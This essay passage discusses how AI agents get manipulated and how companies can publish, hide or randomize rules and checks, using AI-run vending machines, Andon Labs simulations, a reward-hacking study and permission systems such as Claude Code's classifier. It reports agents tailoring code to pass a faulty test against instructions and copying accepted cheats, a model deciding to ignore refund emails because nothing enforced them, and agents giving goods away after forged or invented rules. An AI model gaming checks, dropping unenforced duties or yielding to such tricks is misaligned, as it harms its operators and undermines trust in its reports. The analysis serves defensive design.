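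Andon Labs had similar trouble elsewhere. By August 2025 it had installed seven AI-run vending machines in technology companies' offices, with more than 500 users. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that people usually tried to fool each machine's agent several times a day, and that the agents often gave discounts despite explicit instructions not to.

In one exchange, an agent offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. A second customer then ordered 1,000 of these credits, and the agent agreed to supply $50,000 of credit for $1,000. As with Schelling's prober, a small concession was followed by a much larger demand. The agent eventually asked Andon Labs for guidance and canceled the orders. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its duty to make a profit helped counter the constant requests, though this depended on someone remembering to do it.

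### Known rules and plain gullibility

In November 2025, journalists at The Wall Street Journal took over as the agent's customers. The agent was strict while only a few of them were in the chat, but it became easier to persuade after nearly 70 had joined. One reporter persuaded it to hold a giveaway after more than 140 messages. Another told it that it was breaking a company rule, which he had invented, and it cut every price to zero. Anthropic then installed the newer version with its AI chief executive. This version resisted for a while, but everything became free again after a reporter produced forged documents in which a board of directors suspended the executive's powers.

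The journalists made up rules that the agent couldn't verify, rather than exploiting a rule they knew. They relied on gullibility, an ordinary weakness like that of a guard who accepts any badge, and didn't have to find a threshold and stop just short of it. By contrast, the customer who bought 1,000 credits had seen the agent sell one and used the offer exactly as it stood. Most of the haggling in Anthropic's office falls between these two cases. The agent had no written rule that persistence earns a discount, but it behaved as if it did, and people can learn an agent's habits as easily as its rules.

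Forgery and the use of a guessed rule need different remedies. An agent that can verify a document or consult a real manager is harder to fool with a forgery, even if the forger knows its instructions. These checks don't stop a customer who has honestly worked out that the shop refunds any claim under $20 and then makes many claims for $19.

Newer agents may be harder to manipulate. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (April 2026) described a boutique run by an AI agent, where a customer tried and failed to bargain over a $75 hoodie and to find out how the agent set its prices. But this was one customer on a single visit, and The Wall Street Journal's first agent had also been strict until dozens of people had spent days trying to manipulate it.

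The earlier shopkeeping agents gave way to customers who had found out what they would concede, but an agent can also stop performing a duty when it notices that nobody enforces it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a simulation by Andon Labs in which AI-run shops competed. Claude Opus 5 paid its customers just $8.54 in refunds over six runs. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. A rival model paid $655 in refunds and still won.

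### Agents that learn what gets accepted

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this second kind of behavior in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

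Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's submissions, labeled "accepted" or "rejected". In the first round, 33 percent cheated, even though the record was empty and they had nobody to copy.

Vaid traced the increase largely to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when agents in teams saw an empty record without the sentence. Both groups were under the same ban on cheating, but the sentence revealed that the ban was barely enforced, since the automatic check looked only at whether the tests passed. Fish sellers in Chile had to discover for themselves that inspectors were lenient about frozen hake, while these agents could read the equivalent in their instructions.

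Seeing a successful cheat had an even larger effect. In the teams, 94 percent of agents cheated after the record showed a teammate's accepted cheat, against 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. That comparison may exaggerate the effect, because some problems are easier to cheat on, and on those an agent is more likely both to see a cheat and to commit one. In a later experiment Vaid controlled the number of accepted cheats in the record, which removes this difficulty:

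| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test instead. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another team's finding that an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, so the exact percentages may not hold for other systems.

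Many agents copied a cheat even after seeing it fail, which suggests they were not purely exploiting weak enforcement. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 still cheated.

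Imitation probably explains part of this. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, and the agents could see code in the record that passed it. They may also have taken acceptance as permission, since their written reasoning often mentioned that the team had apparently found the approach acceptable. Like a fish seller who hides hake behind a price board, the agents had learned how the rule was enforced in practice. But the seller knows he is breaking the law, while an agent that reads "accepted" may conclude that the ban no longer applies.

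Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on new work in the same conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70 percent of them cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 percent versus 32 percent.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Cheating spread on only one of the two problems Vaid gave the networks. On the other, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule, so a single cheater doesn't always lead others to cheat.

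Warnings worked best when they came early. When an honest agent posted in the team chat that the test was faulty and that the rules forbade getting around it, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, while 82 percent copied one that the record had marked as accepted.

Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, so that agents can't learn from the record that cheating succeeds. None of the 17 experiments tested this. The change should reduce accepted cheats. But agents that copy cheats marked as rejected might also copy cheats that failed a hidden test, unless someone removed those from the record.

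## Standing permissions for AI agents: what to publish, hide and vary

The agents in Vaid's experiments cheated more when a sentence in their instructions revealed how weak the checks were. Companies that deploy agents have to decide how much of their rules and checks to reveal. These rules include behavior documents, which describe how a model should act in general, and permission settings, which determine what an agent may do without asking a person first.

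### Behavior documents

In 2024, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The current version dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a new structure built around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command, which gives some instructions priority over others. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users and developers can override the defaults but not the hard rules, such as the one against helping somebody make a bomb. For example, a user can generally get the model to roast him, despite a default against abuse.

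Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in practice. But he noticed a longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions, and a new note that the model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the work or acting indirectly. Both changes make it harder to exploit a rule that covers too little, but only if the model can recognize the rule's spirit when somebody argues for a narrow reading.

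Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model Claude. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), the company replaced the 2023 version in January 2026, partly because Claude had struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) describes the new version as relying more on principles than on rigid rules, but keeping a few hard constraints, including a ban on helping with biological weapons. Mowshowitz thinks the constitution and the Model Spec now differ more than before, because OpenAI writes rules of action while Anthropic emphasizes character.

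An opponent can't find a sharp threshold in a principle, but an honest user also learns less from it about what to expect. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) criticized the 2023 constitution because Claude itself balanced the principles, so readers couldn't tell what it was supposed to do when they conflicted. The American drafters who refused to list every sign of hostile intent accepted the same trade-off.

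OpenAI says it publishes the Spec so that readers can tell whether a surprising behavior is a bug or intended, criticize the rules, and see when they change. The Spec leaves out training recipes and some internal policy distinctions, and it describes the model but not the monitoring around it. OpenAI says it omits technical details because they may change while the intended behavior stays the same, and it doesn't argue that secrecy makes them more effective.

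Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. So someone who wants to exploit a model still has to test it, just as the Taliban had to watch what soldiers did.

Testing can also expose a document that the company hasn't published, whereas an army's opponents might have to capture a copy of its orders. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that in late 2025 Richard Weiss talked the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 into reciting a long description of its values. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training, and released the full constitution in January.

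### What agents may do without asking

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has several permission settings. In Manual mode, the user has to approve most file edits, commands and network requests. In auto mode, that job goes to a separate model called the classifier. Auto mode is now the default for most sessions in which a person works directly with the agent, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

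Users can also write rules that allow an action, deny it, or require approval each time. Anthropic notes that the software, not the model, enforces these rules. Someone who talks the model into trying a forbidden action still can't make it happen. The AI shopkeepers that customers talked into discounts apparently had no such software check.

Anyone with Claude Code can print the classifier's built-in rules. Some are unconditional, such as the one against sending private data to outsiders. Others don't apply if the user has specifically asked for the action. Anthropic gives the example of a "force push", which can overwrite other people's work in a shared code repository. A request to clean up the repository doesn't authorize a force push, but a request to force-push a particular branch does.

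Developers need to read these rules because Anthropic expects them to adapt them to their own systems. Each organization lists the servers and storage it trusts in its own settings. The general rule is public, but these local details can stay private, much as with NATO's tactical directive.

Asking a person to approve everything is not a safe alternative. OpenAI found that people using Codex, its coding agent, approve commands they don't fully understand, because they either lack the expertise or are tired of reviewing. A sizable minority of users inside the company had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a programmer might want to do. OpenAI now has a separate agent grade many of these approval requests.

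Agents that spend money are still more tightly restricted. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, can buy things through ChatGPT Wallet, which the company launched in November 2026. OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase, such as a fingerprint scan (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). But according to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, OpenAI expects users will later approve purchases in advance by setting a spending limit, a category or a time period. If many people then choose a limit of $50, sellers will soon guess it, and some will charge $49 for things no human buyer would have approved.

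OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes how users can define what their dots may do alone, and how a separate check runs before a dot acts. That check could stop the $49 trick if it considers whether the purchase makes sense, but not if it only compares the price with the limit.

### How software differs from troops

A driver who probes a checkpoint can be killed, but someone testing how large a refund a store's agent will pay without human review risks only losing a customer account. He can use the same halving method that finds a checkpoint's warning distance, and he needs seven claims to find a limit that is a whole number of dollars from $1 to $128.

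An adversary can also repeat a failed attempt. Language models don't always respond to the same request in the same way, so a trick that fails once may work later. If it works only one time in 20, a person who tries it 20 times has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Unpredictability deters people from testing soldiers because a wrong guess may be fatal, but it doesn't deter anyone who can keep testing an AI agent without penalty.

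Copies of an agent usually share the same model and instructions, so a gap in one exists in all of them. A customer who finds a gap can post it online, and thousands of others can use it the same afternoon.

The store can log every attempt, whereas soldiers rarely know who is watching their checkpoint. If false claimants have learned the limit, claims will bunch just below it. But shops sell many things for $49, and some of those really do arrive broken, so the store has to compare the claims with its prices before concluding that people are exploiting the limit. Logging works only on systems that the company runs, because anyone who downloads a model can test it in private.

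A store can also lower the refund limit for every copy of its agent within minutes, whereas a military may have to reissue its soldiers' pocket cards when its rules change. Other rules for AI agents are harder to change. Anthropic can switch off auto mode from its own servers, but many of Claude Code's other protections depend on which version a user has installed. Training takes even longer, and OpenAI acknowledges that training may lag behind changes to its Model Spec. A company can therefore close a gap faster by changing a setting or adding a separate check than by retraining the model.

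### Random review of a $49 refund

Suppose a store's agent pays refund claims of up to $50 without review. A customer buys a $49 lamp, receives it in perfect condition, and claims it arrived broken. If nobody reviews the claim, he gains $49. If an employee reviews it, she refuses the refund and the customer loses L, which might be the value of an account the store then closes.

If the store reviews a random share p of these claims, the customer can expect to gain (1 − p) × 49 − p × L from a false claim. When p is greater than 49/(49 + L), this is negative and the false claim isn't worth making.

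If his account is worth $500 to him, because of warranties and loyalty points, the store has to review about 9 percent of claims. But if he can open a new account for $2 and doesn't care about losing the old one, the store has to review 96 percent. With 1,000 small claims a day and five minutes per review, the store would need about seven and a half hours of reviewing a day in the first case and 80 in the second.

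These figures assume that reviewers catch every false claim. If they catch only half, the store must review twice as many claims, which is about 18 percent of them when L is $500. At that catch rate, even reviewing every claim won't deter him when L is $2.

The obvious remedy is to make L larger, but that would also hurt honest customers whose claims are rejected by mistake. If reviewers check 90 honest claims a day and wrongly reject 2 percent, almost two innocent customers a day lose accounts worth $500. A quick appeal to a second person would help. The store could instead reserve instant refunds for accounts that are at least a year old. False claimants could then no longer use a new $2 account, but honest new customers would have to wait for a review.

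Random review burdens honest customers less than most defenses do, since over 90 percent get their money at once when L is high. It also works when everybody knows about it, as long as nobody can predict which claims the store will review. It is unsuitable for large or irreversible actions. To deter false claims of $10,000, the store would have to review 95 percent of claims that size even when L is $500, so it might as well review them all.

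### Judging claims together

A customer with disposable accounts who faces a 10 percent review rate gains an average of $43.90 per false claim. Twenty such claims bring him $878, though none exceeds the agent's limit. A coast guard that judges each water cannon incident separately is vulnerable to the same salami tactics.

Suppose the store limits each customer to $100 in unreviewed refunds in any 90-day period. A customer's third $49 claim would then go to a person for review. The limit would also trigger a review if someone split a false $392 claim into eight parts.

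It doesn't stop a customer who can open another account for $2, because each new account starts at zero and lets him take up to $98. The store therefore has to tie the limit to something that costs more to replace, such as a payment card or a delivery address. Even then, the limit won't stop a thousand strangers who read online that the store pays $49 claims and make one each. A daily limit of $5,000 for the whole store would send their claims to a person after the first 102.

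Both limits inconvenience honest customers. An office manager who orders for 40 people may reach $100 through ordinary breakages, and family members who share an address may use up one another's allowance. Once the store hits its daily limit, everyone has to wait for a person. A vandal who doesn't want the money could trigger the daily limit on purpose.

Honest AI agents can also look suspicious to a system that judges a series of acts, for example by placing 20 small orders in a minute. OpenAI tells businesses that want to accept its wallet to make sure they don't inadvertently block agents and that their payment and risk systems recognize agents' legitimate purchases. Some businesses block agents deliberately. Steele reports that Amazon moved almost immediately to stop Meta's shopping agent from using its site.

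### Review near the limit

The store could have a person check every claim between $40 and $50. A false claimant who learns this will ask for $39, so the store has in effect lowered its limit to $40. It loses $10 less on each false claim, but honest customers with $45 claims wait longer.

A better design replaces the sharp limit with a chance of review that rises with the size of the claim. The store can set this chance with the earlier formula, which works for any amount. The table shows the review rate the store must exceed to deter a false claim of each size.

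| False claim | Review rate if L is $500 | Review rate if L is $2 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2.0% | 83.3% |
| $25 | 4.8% | 92.6% |
| $49 | 8.9% | 96.1% |
| $100 | 16.7% | 98.0% |
| $500 | 50.0% | 99.6% |

If L is $500 for every customer and the store stays slightly above these rates, a claimant who knows the whole schedule gains nothing by choosing one amount over another. Honest customers with larger claims also benefit, because a person now reviews about one in six $100 claims instead of all of them. But L differs between customers, so a schedule that deters a loyal customer won't deter one who opened an account yesterday.

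Some actions don't involve an amount, so the company can't set a sliding scale for them. In Claude Code, for example, a user can require human approval before the agent sends code to a shared repository. Anthropic warns that a simple rule of this kind matches only commands that begin in a particular way, so it misses the same action written slightly differently. It recommends a check that inspects the full command. Publishing the weakness reveals it to anyone who wants to exploit it, but without the warning, developers would rely on an approval step that some commands skip.

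When an agent asks for approval too often, people review less of what it does. Codex users, for example, approved whole classes of commands to avoid more questions. A company that wants people to read what they approve has to ask them rarely.

### How often to change the rules

Frequently revising a rule can mislead honest people as well as opponents, as in Shao and colleagues' model. How much it hurts them depends on what the rule is for. An honest customer has to know what counts as a valid claim and how long he has to make one. If the store shortens the period from 30 days to 14 without warning, it cheats people who planned around the old rule. But the customer doesn't need to know how large a claim must be before a person reviews it, because he would make the same claim anyway. The store can change that threshold every day with little effect on him, though his refund may sometimes take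 longer.

Anthropic updates the classifier's default rules from one release to the next, and organizations that add their own rules to the defaults receive the updates. An organization that replaces a default list with its own stops receiving updates to that list, so its agents may keep a gap that Anthropic has closed in the default version.

### The case for full publicity

Supporters of publishing the rules can argue that opponents will learn them anyway, so secrecy mainly keeps honest people ignorant. Weiss's experience with Claude supports this argument, as does the fact that someone can easily find a refund limit with seven claims. OpenAI adds that publication is fairer, because people need to understand how and why an AI system treats them as it does in order to challenge it. It also argues that published rules limit the company, because it has to make any change explicit.

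Publishing the rules also encourages better design. Cryptographers have long tried to build systems that stay secure when the enemy knows everything about them except the key. In the refund example, the random choice of which claims to review acts as the key. The store can publish the $50 limit, the cumulative limit and the review rate, and a dishonest customer still can't tell whether an employee will review his claim.

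As with Lazear's police patrols, whether the store should publish its review rate depends on how many reviews it can afford. If it reviews 10 percent of claims and L is $500, a false claim costs the claimant $5.90 on average. The store should announce that rate, because someone who guesses it is 2 percent will file a false claim. If the store can afford to review only 5 percent, a false claim earns $21.55 on average, and everybody could work that out from a published rate. Keeping the rate secret may then deter people who overestimate it, at least until they compare experiences.

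### The case for secrecy

Secrecy is easiest to defend for the signals a company uses to detect cheating. Suppose the store's software flags a claim when the photograph of the broken lamp has appeared in an earlier claim. Once the store publishes this rule, cheats will take new photographs. An honest customer loses little by not knowing the rule, since he takes his own photograph anyway.

It is harder to decide whether to publish detailed examples in a behavior document. OpenAI prefers examples close to an important decision boundary because these are the most informative. Honest developers can use them to learn what the model will do, but people with bad intentions can also use them to learn where the model should stop refusing. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. Obvious examples are also less useful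 to people looking for a way around the rules, but that is a poor reason to write them, since the model and its honest users need guidance most in the difficult cases.

The usual compromise is to publish the principles and hide the detection details. This harms honest people whom the system wrongly flags. A customer who learns only that his claim "failed a security check" can't correct the mistake, and outsiders can't tell whether the store refuses claims from some neighborhoods more often than others. The store could have a person review his claim and let an independent auditor examine the hidden signals.

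Anthropic discloses more in Claude Code's auto mode. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code shows the user the name of the rule and records the denial, and the user can look up the rule's full wording. This suits a setting where most people reading the rules are developers trying to get work done. But a refund desk that explained every refusal this precisely would show people who want to cheat how to get around its rules.

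A company that hides its detection signals has to keep them away from the model that talks to customers, because anything in that model's instructions or training may come out in conversation, as Claude's constitution did. A separate program can check the photograph and return only "pay" or "review", so nobody can persuade the agent to reveal signals it was never given.
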